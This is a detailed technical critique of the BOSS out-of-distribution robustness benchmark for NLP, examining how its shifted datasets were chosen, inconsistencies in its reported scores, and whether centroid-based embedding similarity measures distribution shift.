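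The BOSS paper describes no such step for SemEval or DynaSent. A tweet like "not bad, could be better" can therefore stay in the test set, while a four-star review with the same wording would be removed from Amazon's. The two largest drops in the table, 41 and 44 points, are on these two datasets, and some of each drop may come from borderline cases that the reference test set lacks.

The mix of labels may matter as well. Yuan and colleagues balanced Amazon's training examples at 10,000 per class, but they don't mention balancing the test split. Online shops tend to receive many more five-star reviews than three-star ones. If the test split kept that mix, most of the reference score comes from clearly positive reviews. On SemEval, which they balanced, neutral tweets make up a third of the test. An easier reference test would raise all of the drops equally and leave the ranking of the candidates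 unchanged, but the borderline cases could change it because they affect only some candidates.

### The full suite

Yuan and colleagues followed the same general approach for four more tasks, with some exceptions. The finished suite has 20 datasets:

| Task | Training dataset (training examples) | Shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Amazon, product reviews (30,000) | DynaSent, adversarial; SemEval, tweets; SST, movie reviews |
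| Toxicity detection | Civil Comments, online comments (60,000) | AdvCivil, adversarial; Implicit Hate, tweets; ToxiGen, machine-generated |
| Natural language inference | MNLI, written and spoken American English (392,662) | ANLI, adversarial; ContractNLI, contracts; WANLI, synthetic |
| Named entity recognition: finding names of people, places and so on | Few-NERD, Wikipedia (131,768) | CoNLL, Reuters news; E-NER, legal texts; WNUT, social media and forums |
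| Extractive question answering: marking the answer in a passage | SQuAD, Wikipedia (87,599) | AdvQA, adversarial; NewsQA, CNN stories; SearchQA, quiz questions with search results |

Four of the fifteen shifted datasets have the source label "adversarial", one for each task except named entity recognition. Two more, WANLI and ToxiGen, are synthetic, meaning a language model helped write them. The labels for these six datasets describe how the examples were made instead of where people write. The other nine are more like GLUE-X's test sets because they consist mainly of text that people wrote for other reasons.

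AdvCivil is the only new dataset in BOSS. Yuan and colleagues couldn't find an adversarial dataset for toxicity that met their aim, so they built one from Civil Comments. An automatic attack added typos and distracting sentences to the comments, and three annotators then removed examples whose meaning was lost or whose label no longer fitted. AdvCivil has 823 examples, the fewest in the suite. With so few, chance alone can move a model's accuracy by about 3 points in either direction. Chance has much less effect on results for Implicit Hate, which has 21,480 examples.

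### What the harder tests revealed

A harder suite is useful if it shows something that easier tests would have hidden. Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to retest five methods that other researchers had proposed for making models more robust. They argued that the earlier evaluations had relied on non-standard benchmarks and might therefore be inaccurate. Their results for models trained on Amazon are below, with averages calculated from the individual scores:

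| Method | How it changes training | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No change | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 | 57.48 |
| EDA | Adds copies of the training texts with words swapped, replaced, inserted or deleted | 46.39 | 48.02 | 75.82 | 56.74 |
| FreeLB | Adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word embeddings | 47.94 | 47.88 | 76.66 | 57.49 |
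| Focal loss | Gives more weight to difficult examples | 46.20 | 50.11 | 76.76 | 57.69 |
| Label smoothing | Trains the model to be a little less certain | 47.31 | 46.35 | 76.19 | 56.62 |
| Ensemble | Pairs the model with another that learns the shortcuts in the data | 41.83 | 54.98 | 63.36 | 53.39 |

None of the methods beats plain fine-tuning by more than about 0.2 points on average. The ensemble gains 5 points on the tweets, but its score on Amazon falls from 90.94 to 50.72. FreeLB did best across the five tasks and improved the score on 9 of the 15 shifted datasets, usually by a small amount. Yuan and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline and that the field needs better methods.

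Researchers could hardly have reached this conclusion on IMDb, because the plain model's performance didn't drop there, leaving no loss for a better method to reduce. This supports the argument for challenging shifts. But Yuan and colleagues don't report how the same methods score on the candidates they rejected. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the methods are weak everywhere or help with ordinary changes of domain and fail mainly on the kinds of test that BOSS selects.

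The suite also suggests that better models are not always more robust. GLUE-X had found a roughly linear relation between reference scores and shifted scores overall. Yuan and colleagues examined this relation separately for each pair of datasets. They trained many versions of their models, varying the model size and the number of training steps, training examples and trainable parameters, and plotted the two scores against each other.

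For named entity recognition, the points lie along a straight line. For question answering, the shifted score rises slowly at first, then much faster once the reference score passes a certain point. For natural language inference, the shifted score falls before it rises. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of middling ability learn a shortcut that works on MNLI but fails elsewhere, such as judging by the words that two sentences share, and that stronger models learn to ignore it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Yuan and colleagues also removed outlying points by hand to make the fitted lines clearer, which makes the exact shapes less certain.

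### Differences between versions and tables

The similarity and model scores above come from the first version of the paper, which Yuan and colleagues posted on 7 June 2023. They revised it for NeurIPS on 26 October 2023 and changed "Benchmark" in the title to "Benchmarks". In the conference abstract, they still describe a suite of 5 tasks and 20 datasets, tested with five robustness methods and five large language models.

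The public BOSS code is older than the paper's October 2023 revision. The last change was on 8 June 2023, one day after the paper's first version, according to an October 2024 record from ecosyste.ms, a website that tracks open-source projects. Anyone who runs the code therefore repeats the June procedure. The instructions follow the order of the protocol, with separate programs for dataset statistics, similarity scores, and training and testing.

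The June version also gives two sets of toxicity detection scores for what should be the same fine-tuned model. One table has 87.15 on Civil Comments and 57.47 on AdvCivil, a drop of 29.68 points. Another has 88.63 and 50.67, a drop of 37.96. The two tables match on the other four tasks. The toxicity scores for EDA are also identical to those for plain fine-tuning on all four datasets, to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

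The size of the probe model is also unclear. The table of sentiment scores lists T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters. The description of the later experiments lists T5-base, which has about 220 million, but the scores for plain fine-tuning are the same in both. Two models of different sizes are very unlikely to have the same scores to the second decimal on every dataset, so one of the names is probably wrong.

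Model size may not matter much for the selected sentiment datasets. Yuan and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, on the full Amazon training set. It scored 90.63 on Amazon, 51.11 on DynaSent, 50.93 on SemEval and 74.13 on SST. The drops from Amazon, about 40 points on both DynaSent and SemEval and 16.5 on SST, are close to those of the smaller model.

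## How far BOSS's selections follow from its criteria

BOSS's protocol is to drop candidates that are too similar to the training dataset. Yet in three of the five tasks, the finished suite includes the candidate most similar to the training dataset and omits the least similar one. Yuan and colleagues explain these choices in an appendix and give the measurements for every candidate, so readers can work out how much each criterion contributed. Allowing only one dataset per text source and then taking the three with the lowest model scores in each task produces all 15 shifted datasets, without using the similarity scores.

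### Toxicity detection

The training dataset is Civil Comments, on which the probe model scores 87.15. There were seven candidates, listed here from most to least similar:

| Candidate | Similarity to Civil Comments | Model's score | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvCivil, adversarial | 95.17 | 57.47 | Kept | Similar only because it was made from Civil Comments; large drop |
| AbuseAnalyzer, posts on the social network Gab | 79.60 | 74.41 | Dropped | Too similar |
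| OLID, tweets | 76.20 | 85.00 | Dropped | Too similar |
| Implicit Hate, tweets | 69.05 | 63.77 | Kept | More challenging than HSOL; large drop |
| Hate Speech, posts on the white-supremacist forum Stormfront | 66.89 | 80.43 | Dropped | Least challenging of the last four |
| ToxiGen, machine-generated | 62.09 | 68.83 | Kept | Large drop |
| HSOL, tweets | 50.96 | 75.98 | Dropped | Same source as Implicit Hate |

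AdvCivil is much closer to Civil Comments than the two datasets that Yuan and colleagues rejected as too similar. They kept it because they had built it from Civil Comments, which they considered an acceptable explanation for the similarity.

BOSS then had to choose between two sets of tweets, HSOL and Implicit Hate. HSOL's tweets contain words from a list of toxic terms, while much of the hatred in Implicit Hate is indirect. BOSS favoured Implicit Hate because indirect toxicity was expected to be harder to detect, and the probe scores supported this. The choice excluded HSOL, the most distant candidate.

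For the last step, Yuan and colleagues write that AdvCivil, Implicit Hate and ToxiGen each cause a drop of more than 20 points, but ToxiGen's drop is only 18.32 by the scores in the table. The paper's second set of toxicity scores gives a drop of 22.89, so they may be describing that run. ToxiGen would be among the three hardest candidates either way.

Two of the chosen datasets, ToxiGen and Implicit Hate, are also close to each other. Their similarity score is 79.79, higher than the 76.20 that ruled out OLID. The protocol only limits similarity to the training dataset, but one of BOSS's three principles is that the datasets within a task should come from diverse distributions.

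### Natural language inference

The model trained on MNLI scores 89.40 on MNLI's own test split. The seven candidates all have different text sources, so only similarity and difficulty could decide between them:

| Candidate | Similarity to MNLI | Model's score | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI, synthetic | 85.23 | 63.32 | Kept | Similar only because it is based on MNLI; large drop |
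| CB, from news, books and telephone calls | 68.11 | 63.40 | Dropped | Too similar |
| SNLI, photo captions | 47.42 | 87.32 | Dropped | Too similar |
| DocNLI, news and Wikipedia | 34.91 | 75.67 | Dropped | Little drop |
| ANLI, adversarial | 16.27 | 36.19 | Kept | Large drop |
| ContractNLI, contracts | 3.62 | 37.06 | Kept | Large drop |
| BioNLI, biomedical abstracts | 2.28 | 77.63 | Dropped | Little drop |

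Yuan and colleagues rejected SNLI, whose semantic similarity to MNLI was 47.42, but kept WANLI, whose similarity was 85.23. They also left out MNLI's mismatched set, which GLUE-X includes, because it is too similar to the matched set, their reference test.

BioNLI is the most distant candidate in the suite, and the reason for dropping it is weak. *BioNLI* (Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian, 2022) pairs the experimental evidence in biomedical abstracts with the scientists' conclusions. It includes false conclusions made by changing the true ones, for example by swapping a protein with the chemical that regulates it. The test set has 2,000 true conclusions and 7,126 false ones, so a program that always answers "not entailed" would score 78.1, slightly more than the MNLI model's 77.63.

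BOSS's copy of the BioNLI test set is larger, with 68,243 examples, and Yuan and colleagues don't report its label balance, so the comparison is only approximate. But nothing else suggests that the dataset is easy. The best model Bastan and colleagues trained on it reached an F1 score only in the mid-70s. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, so a model can't score well just by giving the most common answer.

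DocNLI is a clearer case. Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021) built it from several older datasets. Many examples pair a news article with its real summary or with one in which a program has changed words, names or a whole sentence. Only 33,128 of the 267,086 test examples, about 12%, are labelled "entailed". Yuan and colleagues removed the examples that came from ANLI, which left 263,886 and hardly changed the balance. A model that always answered "not entailed" would score about 88, about 12 points more than the MNLI model.

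A score of 75.67 on such a dataset therefore doesn't show that the model handles the shift well. Yin and colleagues evaluated models by F1, on which random guessing scores 19.91, whereas Yuan and colleagues used accuracy for inference. They balanced the labels of most of their sentiment and toxicity datasets, but not of their inference datasets, which they said had no serious imbalance. With balanced labels, DocNLI's score could have been quite different, and WANLI might have lost its place in the suite.

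### Named entity recognition

Few datasets mark the same types of names, so Yuan and colleagues accepted candidates whose types only partly overlapped and converted the labels to match. In CrossNER, for example, albums, magazines and musical instruments all became "product". They also replaced T5 with another pretrained model, DeBERTa, because T5 does poorly on this task. The scores are F1, and DeBERTa scores 79.89 on its training dataset, Few-NERD.

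| Candidate | Similarity to Few-NERD | Model's score | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNER, Wikipedia | 87.47 | 66.63 | Dropped | Same source as Few-NERD |
| CoNLL, Reuters news | 73.76 | 69.10 | Kept | One of the three left |
| WNUT, social media and forums | 45.74 | 45.45 | Kept | One of the three left |
| E-NER, legal texts | 42.29 | 48.01 | Kept | One of the three left |

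Excluding CrossNER for its text source left exactly three candidates, so the other criteria were not needed to choose among them. Yuan and colleagues add that the similarity scores and performance drops also support leaving CrossNER out. The similarity score does, but the drop doesn't, because the model loses 13.26 points on CrossNER and only 10.79 on CoNLL, which they kept.

CoNLL's drop is also smaller than the drops of 11.77 and 13.73 points that counted as little degradation on BioNLI and DocNLI. F1 points and accuracy points aren't strictly comparable, but the difference shows how much the label "challenging" depended on the other candidates for the same task.

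### Question answering

The last training dataset is SQuAD, with a reference score of 93.14. Its scores are also F1, computed on the words of each answer, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.

| Candidate | Similarity to SQuAD | Model's score | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, adversarial | 96.29 | 51.19 | Kept | Similar only because it is based on SQuAD; large drop |
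| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 75.72 | 73.15 | Dropped | Same source as SQuAD |
| NaturalQuestions, Google searches | 73.50 | 64.54 | Dropped | Too similar |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 72.99 | 74.08 | Dropped | Same source as SQuAD |
| SearchQA, quiz questions with Google results | 69.22 | 37.47 | Kept | Large drop |
| NewsQA, CNN stories | 51.98 | 63.77 | Kept | Large drop |
| SQuAD Shifts, four sources | 42.83 | 89.02 | Dropped | Least challenging |

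(The paper actually says that HotpotQA and TriviaQA "are considered". The next sentences rule out NaturalQuestions "either", so a "not" has probably gone missing.)

The rule of one dataset per source justifies excluding NaturalQuestions better than the paper's stated reason, similarity to the training dataset. BOSS lists Google search as a source for both NaturalQuestions and SearchQA, so the rule would have allowed only one of them. NaturalQuestions has a similarity score of 73.50, but CoNLL stayed in the suite with a score of 73.76 against its own training dataset.

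SQuAD Shifts is the most distant candidate and the easiest. It contains 29,753 questions, written by SQuAD's procedure, about passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. BOSS has a single score for all four sources, which may hide a large drop on one of them. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports the Amazon results separately. On the Amazon passages, the eight systems with the highest SQuAD scores lost 13.9 to 36.0 points, while three human annotators lost 7.6 to 11.2.

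Those figures count only exact matches, so they aren't directly comparable with BOSS's F1 scores. Even on its own, the Amazon part might not have been among the three hardest candidates, but it would have tested a realistic change, from encyclopedia articles to product reviews, on which models' scores fell more than people's. Yuan and colleagues made it easier to reject by pooling it with new Wikipedia passages.

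### A similarity limit without exceptions

Yuan and colleagues never state a maximum similarity, but their decisions imply one. In the four tasks that used the usual version of SimCSE, a limit of about 71 would account for every dataset they rejected as too similar. Only three chosen datasets, AdvCivil, AdvQA and CoNLL, exceed it. The inference task used a different version, which gave mostly lower scores, and its implied limit is between 34.91 and 47.42. WANLI is the only chosen inference dataset above that limit. The selections were therefore more consistent than the lack of a stated threshold suggests. Four of the 15 are exceptions, and the paper explains three of them.

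All three of the explained exceptions brought in a harder dataset. If the designers had applied the implied limits strictly and followed the rest of the protocol, AdvCivil, WANLI and AdvQA would have given way to easier ones:

| Task | Exception | Replacement | Average drop in BOSS | Average drop with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | AdvCivil | Hate Speech | 23.8 | 16.1 |
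| Inference | WANLI | DocNLI | 43.9 | 39.8 |
| Question answering | AdvQA | SQuAD Shifts | 42.3 | 29.7 |

For question answering, one exception to the criteria accounts for more than 12 points of the average performance drop. For entity recognition, applying the criteria strictly would have excluded CoNLL and left only two shifted datasets, since CrossNER comes from the same source as the training dataset and could not have taken CoNLL's place.

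Like DynaSent, AdvCivil and AdvQA pass the rule about text sources only because they are labeled "adversarial". Both come from the same source as their training dataset, which was the reason for dropping CrossNER. AdvQA, for example, consists of new questions based on SQuAD.

### Selecting by one rule at a time

Another way to see what each criterion contributed is to repeat the selection with only one of them. Yuan and colleagues didn't do this, but their tables contain everything it requires. One rule takes the three candidates with the lowest model scores in each task, and the other takes the three with the lowest similarity to the training dataset. The table counts how many of BOSS's choices each rule reproduces, with the number that three random picks would match on average:

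| Task | Candidates | Lowest model scores | Most distant | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Toxicity detection | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Inference | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Entity recognition | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Question answering | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Total | 31 | 14 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 7.6 of 15 |

Random picks do quite well because there are so few candidates. With seven candidates, each of BOSS's three choices has a 3 in 7 chance of being picked, so three random picks match about 1.3 of them on average. With four candidates, any three picks include at least two of BOSS's choices.

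Selecting by the model's scores alone reproduces 14 of BOSS's 15 choices, differing only in picking CrossNER instead of CoNLL. Random picks would match 14 or more only about once in 70,000 attempts. Selecting by distance alone reproduces 10, and random picks would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The five choices missed by distance are Implicit Hate and four adversarial or synthetic datasets: DynaSent, AdvCivil, WANLI and AdvQA.

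Excluding the three datasets derived from the training data, which might make this comparison unfair to distance, leaves 12 choices. Selecting by distance reproduces 8 of them, selecting by the model's scores reproduces 11, and selecting at random would reproduce 5.75 on average.

The model's scores predict the suite well, which is unsurprising because the last step of the protocol keeps the candidates with the largest drops. The earlier steps should remove some candidates first, but the scores alone give a different suite only if those steps remove one of the hardest candidates. This happened once, when the text-source rule removed CrossNER. Adding that rule raises the match from 14 to all 15 for the model's scores, and from 10 to 11 for distance.

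Yuan and colleagues did use the similarity scores to reject five datasets as too similar, but none of the five was among the three hardest for its task. The model lost only about 2 points on OLID and SNLI, so both criteria supported rejecting them. NaturalQuestions missed the hardest three by 0.77 points.

CB scored only 0.08 points above WANLI. It has just 306 test examples, so each one changes its score by about a third of a point. One more wrong answer would have put CB below WANLI, and the similarity rule would then have decided a place in the suite.

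### Whether distance and difficulty agree

If semantic distance and performance drop both measure the size of a shift, the model should do better on candidates that are more similar to its training data. The correlation between similarity and score would then be positive. It ranges from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relation. Calculated from BOSS's tables, the correlations are:

| Task | Candidates | All candidates | Without the derived dataset |
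|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 6 | +0.39 | – |
| Toxicity detection | 7 | −0.41 | +0.19, without AdvCivil |
| Inference | 7 | +0.31 | +0.40, without WANLI |
| Entity recognition | 4 | +0.93 | – |
| Question answering | 7 | −0.52 | −0.40, without AdvQA |

The sign of the correlation differs from task to task. In toxicity detection and question answering, the model tends to do worse on the candidates that are more similar to its training data. In toxicity detection, this pattern is due to AdvCivil alone. In question answering, the correlation stays negative without AdvQA, mainly because SQuAD Shifts is both the most distant and the easiest candidate. Leaving out SQuAD Shifts as well changes the correlation to +0.18.

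Removing a single dataset can reverse the sign of a correlation, so these correlations are weak evidence. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 with seven points and ±0.95 with four. None of the correlations reaches its threshold, including the +0.93 for entity recognition. The results are consistent with a weak positive relation in every task, but also with no relation in any of them.

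The low correlations make it harder to treat a high score on one criterion as confirmation of the other, though they aren't a reason to avoid using both, as the case of IMDb showed. A designer who wants datasets that are both distant and difficult has to require both, which BOSS didn't do for AdvCivil, WANLI or AdvQA.

### Judgement against a fixed cut-off

The best defence of the exceptions is that the similarity score can miss the change that makes a dataset useful. For question answering, Yuan and colleagues embedded only the passages. AdvQA's new questions were written to fool models, so comparing passages would show almost no difference from SQuAD. Yet the model's score fell from 93.14 on SQuAD to 51.19 on AdvQA. A fixed similarity cut-off would have removed this revealing test because the embeddings left out the questions.

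A drop in performance is also easier to explain on a derived dataset than on a distant one. AdvCivil keeps the subject matter of Civil Comments, so a change of topic can't explain the drop of nearly 30 points. It must come mostly from the typos, the distracting sentences or the way the designers selected the examples. On ContractNLI, topic, vocabulary and text length all change together.

Any exact cut-off would be hard to justify, since nobody has shown that a dataset scoring 70 is shifted but one scoring 72 is not. Yuan and colleagues sensibly used numbers alongside judgement when they preferred Implicit Hate to HSOL. They looked at the tweets' content, made a prediction, and found that the model's scores supported it.

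BOSS is inconsistent in applying this judgement to AdvQA but not to the datasets it rejected. NaturalQuestions uses queries that people typed into Google, so its questions may also differ from SQuAD's in ways that comparing passages would miss. The model loses 28.6 points on it. If similar passages are acceptable in AdvQA because the questions differ, they should be acceptable in NaturalQuestions too. The fact that AdvQA is based on SQuAD explains their similarity but doesn't reduce it.

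A more consistent rule would reject a similar dataset only if the model also does well on it. This rule would still reject OLID and SNLI. It would accept AdvCivil, WANLI and AdvQA without special treatment, along with NaturalQuestions, CB and perhaps AbuseAnalyzer, on which the model loses 12.74 points. Choosing the three hardest candidates from different sources would then produce the current BOSS suite, though CB would miss selection behind WANLI by less than one test example.

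## Whether embedding distance measures a distribution shift

BOSS's semantic similarity scores can justify accepting or rejecting a dataset only if they reflect how much its distribution differs from the training data's, and they do so in part. A low score is good evidence that two datasets contain different texts, usually about different subjects, but a high score is weaker evidence that they are alike. Datasets with the same average embedding can still differ in how much their texts vary, what their labels mean and how hard they are. The published evidence also suggests that distances are more reliable for identifying text from the same dataset than for predicting how far a model's score will fall.

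### What the score computes

Let a₁, …, aₘ be the embeddings of the texts in dataset A and b₁, …, bₙ those in dataset B. The average embedding of each dataset, its centroid, is

ā = (1/m) Σᵢ aᵢ and b̄ = (1/n) Σⱼ bⱼ,

and BOSS's score is

S(A, B) = 100 · (ā · b̄) / (‖ā‖ ‖b̄‖).

The dot product of two averages equals the average of all the dot products between their members. If every embedding has length 1, an equivalent formula is therefore

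S(A, B) = 100 · C(A, B) / √(C(A, A) · C(B, B)).

C(A, B) is the average cosine over all pairs of texts with one from each dataset. C(A, A) and C(B, B) are the same average within each dataset, including each text paired with itself.

Because of the division, any dataset scores 100 against itself, however varied its texts are, which is not true of the plain average C(A, B). Pokharel and Agrawal (2023), in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, used a plain average of this kind and found SST-2's training data less similar to its own test split (0.66) than to IMDb (0.77). BOSS's version should avoid this mistake because it corrects for the variety within SST-2.

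The division also enlarges small similarities. Suppose the average cosine is only 0.1 between texts from different datasets and 0.2 between texts from the same dataset. The score is then 50 even though most pairs of texts have little in common, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that the datasets are half alike.

### Two datasets with one centroid

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first increases the more a text is about restaurants, and the second is positive for praise and negative for complaints. Dataset A has four blunt reviews, such as "Best ramen in town" and "Awful service", at (4, 4), (6, 4), (4, −4) and (6, −4). Dataset B has four guarded reviews, such as "The noodles were fine, I suppose", at (4, 0), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1).

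Both centroids are (5, 0), so the similarity score is 100. But praise and complaints lie eight units apart in A and at most two units apart in B. A model trained on A could easily perform poorly on B.

The score does not capture this because averaging a balanced dataset cancels out the sentiment. If the positive reviews centre on t + s, where t is the topic and s the sentiment, and the negative ones centre on t − s, an equal mix averages to t, however large s is. Yuan and colleagues balanced the labels of most of their sentiment and toxicity datasets, so the scores for those tasks probably reflect topic and style more than the sentiment or toxicity the model has to classify. This may help explain why DynaSent and Yelp have a similarity score of 88.99 while the Amazon model's accuracy on them differs by 42 points.

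MMD, the measure used in GLUE-X, does detect the difference between A and B. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika et al., 2020) defines it as the distance between two averages, calculated after a function φ gives each embedding new coordinates. A simple φ might keep the old coordinates and add their squares. The average squared sentiment is 16 in A and 0.5 in B, so the two averages no longer match. Commonly used kernels make MMD sensitive to many more features of a distribution in the same way.

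Here is how the centroid score and three other measures compare on the example:

| Measure | What it compares | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Centroid cosine × 100 | The directions of the two averages | 100, the maximum similarity |
| MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of width 2 | Closeness within each dataset and between them | 0.65, where 0 would mean no difference |
| Wasserstein distance | How far the texts must move, on average, to turn one dataset into the other | 3.6 units |
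| Proxy A-distance (PAD) | How well a classifier can tell which dataset a text comes from | 1, the maximum, for a classifier that makes no mistakes |

A weakness of MMD is that its result depends on the kernel's width, the distance within which two texts count as close. With a very wide kernel, MMD mostly compares the centroids again.

Averaging a real dataset's embeddings into one centroid can also obscure its clusters. SQuAD Shifts has four sources and a similarity of only 42.83 to SQuAD. Its Wikipedia part must be much closer than that, but a single centroid can't show the difference.

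Kashyap and colleagues tested whether datasets form separate groups. They computed silhouette coefficients, which compare each text's distance from its own dataset with its distance from the nearest other dataset. A coefficient of 1 means clear separation, 0 means overlap, and a negative value means that many texts lie closer to another dataset. With cosine distance, the coefficients were −0.18 for part-of-speech tagging, −0.25 for entity recognition and −0.20 for sentiment. They concluded that a dataset is not a single domain and recommended finding domains by clustering the texts. BOSS's method represents each dataset by one point, which assumes that a dataset is a single domain.

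### Background and semantic shift

A large distance can also come from features that don't matter to the task. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which correlate strongly with the label, and background features, which don't depend on it. Its example of background shift is a move from IMDb to book reviews on GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay much the same, but the surrounding words are about books instead of films. Semantic shift occurs when the features tied to the label change, as when a test set contains classes absent from training.

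The word "semantic" is confusing here, because BOSS's semantic similarity score probably measures mostly background shift. BOSS avoids semantic shift in the sense of new classes by training on Amazon, which has all three sentiment labels. The remaining differences that the embeddings can capture are largely in subject matter and style, such as reviews of films instead of blenders.

This helps explain how IMDb can be distant from Amazon but still easy. A sentiment model can ignore the subject of a review if the words of praise stay the same. Background shift is still worth testing, because models sometimes learn to rely on the background. A model might learn that reviews mentioning batteries are usually negative, and then misjudge a positive camera review that mentions them.

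Arora and colleagues add that the two types of shift can occur together, as they probably do in tweets. Tweets differ from product reviews in subject, and their writers also express approval differently, for example by calling something "sick". A single similarity score can't show how much of the distance comes from each type.

### What the embedded text leaves out

BOSS computes its scores from texts alone, so they can't show concept shift. If somebody relabelled every three-star Amazon review as negative, the relabelled dataset would still score 100 against the original. Kashyap and colleagues say they assume p(y|x) stays fixed, because checking it would require labels from the new domain. That assumption is reasonable without such labels, but Yuan and colleagues had labels for every candidate.

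Pokharel and Agrawal's results contain what looks like an accidental example. They trained BERT on two-label sentiment datasets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, so guessing would score 50%. The model trained on IMDb scored 87% on Yelp but 17% on SST-2. The model trained on SST-2 scored 89% on its own test split but 21% on IMDb and 16% on Yelp. But when Hendrycks and colleagues trained a BERT model on SST-2, it scored 87.5% on IMDb.

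A model is very unlikely to be wrong 80% of the time by accident. Most likely, SST-2's labels were reversed relative to those of the other two datasets. Swapping them would raise the low scores to between 79% and 84%. This is an inference, because Pokharel and Agrawal don't comment on the low scores. No distance between texts could have revealed such an error, because swapping the labels doesn't change the texts.

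Label shift is easier to detect, but only indirectly, when it moves the centroid. In the earlier example, an equal mix of positive and negative reviews had its centroid at t. With three positive reviews for every negative one, the centroid moves to t + s/2. The score would fall a little, but a small change of topic could produce the same drop. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets label shift aside because it mostly reflects how people curated the data rather than the geometry of the inputs, and because it needs different estimation tools.

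Changes in the mix of labels may not explain much either. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* predicted scores on new test sets from changes in the mix of answer types. The predicted scores were far too high, so these changes accounted for little of the observed drops.

For two tasks, BOSS embeds only part of the input. An inference example consists of a premise and a hypothesis, a sentence that may or may not follow from the premise, and Yuan and colleagues embedded only the premises. Their score therefore misses differences between the datasets' hypotheses, which average about 10 words in MNLI and 72 in DocNLI's test set. ContractNLI uses the same fixed set of hypotheses for every contract. In BioNLI the hypotheses are the true and altered conclusions, so BOSS's score would be the same if every conclusion were true.

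For question answering, they embedded the passages without the questions, which had the consequences for AdvQA and NaturalQuestions described above. Entity recognition has a milder version of this problem because its labels belong to individual words, while SimCSE produces one embedding for the whole sentence.

There is a case for these shortcuts, because premises and passages contain most of the words and differences in subject matter usually appear there. The scores measure how far apart the source texts are, which is worth knowing, but they don't measure the distance between complete task examples.

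### Two embedding models, two scales

Yuan and colleagues considered the supervised version of SimCSE the best available, and used the unsupervised version only for natural language inference, to avoid the possible bias described above. This was sensible, because a model trained on the texts of some candidates but not others might place the ones it was trained on closer together, or further apart, for reasons unrelated to the shift.

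The drawback is that the inference scores have a different scale. The lowest score for any pair of datasets in the other four tasks is 19.43, for SST and Yelp. In the inference task, 10 of the 28 pairs score below that, and ContractNLI and SNLI score −7.17. Part of the reason may be that contracts and photo captions really are further apart than any two sets of reviews. Running both versions on the same pairs would show how much of the difference comes from the model, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

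### Crowding and text length

Embeddings from many language models are anisotropic, meaning that they cluster in one region of the space and share a large common component. This makes cosine similarities misleadingly high. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but it drops to −1 after their shared component, (10, 0), is subtracted from both.

The cosines Pokharel and Agrawal report look crowded in this way. They used word2vec, an older method that assigns each word a fixed vector. All 36 of their average cosines lie between 0.58 and 0.92, even for datasets as different as science questions and commonsense questions. On this scale, a difference of 0.05 may be large or just noise.

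Averaging can make crowding worse because it cancels out the differences between texts and leaves what they share. If every embedding contained the same small common part and otherwise pointed in a random direction, individual texts would have almost nothing in common. The centroids of two large datasets would still be almost identical.

SimCSE embeddings are less dominated by a common component than those of most models. Gao and colleagues reported that SimCSE's training spreads embeddings more evenly through the space. BOSS's inference scores support this, since scores near zero and below would be impossible if a large common component dominated. The evidence for the supervised version is less clear. All its scores are positive, but this could be because the datasets within a task share a subject, such as opinions or hateful posts. Subtracting the average embedding of a large, unrelated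 collection before computing the scores would help to show whether a common component or a shared subject makes them positive. MMD with a Gaussian kernel avoids the problem of a common component because it depends only on differences between embeddings, and subtraction removes any part they all share.

Text length can distort the scores too. Both versions of SimCSE in BOSS are built on RoBERTa, which accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The contracts in ContractNLI average about 1,700 words, compared with 19 for MNLI's premises. Yuan and colleagues don't mention splitting long texts. If they truncated the contracts, ContractNLI's score reflects only about the first quarter of each one, which often lists the parties and defines terms.

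Length might also affect the embeddings directly, since a long text covers more subjects than a short one. In BOSS's inference task, candidates whose average length is closer to MNLI's tend to have higher similarity scores, but the rank correlation of 0.68 isn't significant with only seven candidates. In question answering, the same correlation is only 0.07. TriviaQA scores 75.72 although its passages are more than five times as long as SQuAD's, while SQuAD Shifts scores 42.83 with passages of nearly the same length as SQuAD's. So length doesn't determine the scores in general, though it may have affected those of some inference datasets.

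### Whether distance predicts a drop

The correlations between similarity and score in BOSS's own tables were weak and changed sign from task to task. Larger studies have had more success with other measures.

Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 measures on 130 pairs of training and test domains. They trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, on each domain, tested it on the others for the same task, and correlated the drops with the distances. Some of the results were:

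| Measure | Parts of speech | Entity recognition | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, from individual texts | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |
| CORAL, which compares how coordinates vary together | 0.349 | 0.484 | 0.267 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, range over four kernels | 0.244 to 0.402 | 0.221 to 0.495 | 0.521 to 0.623 |
| PAD | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |

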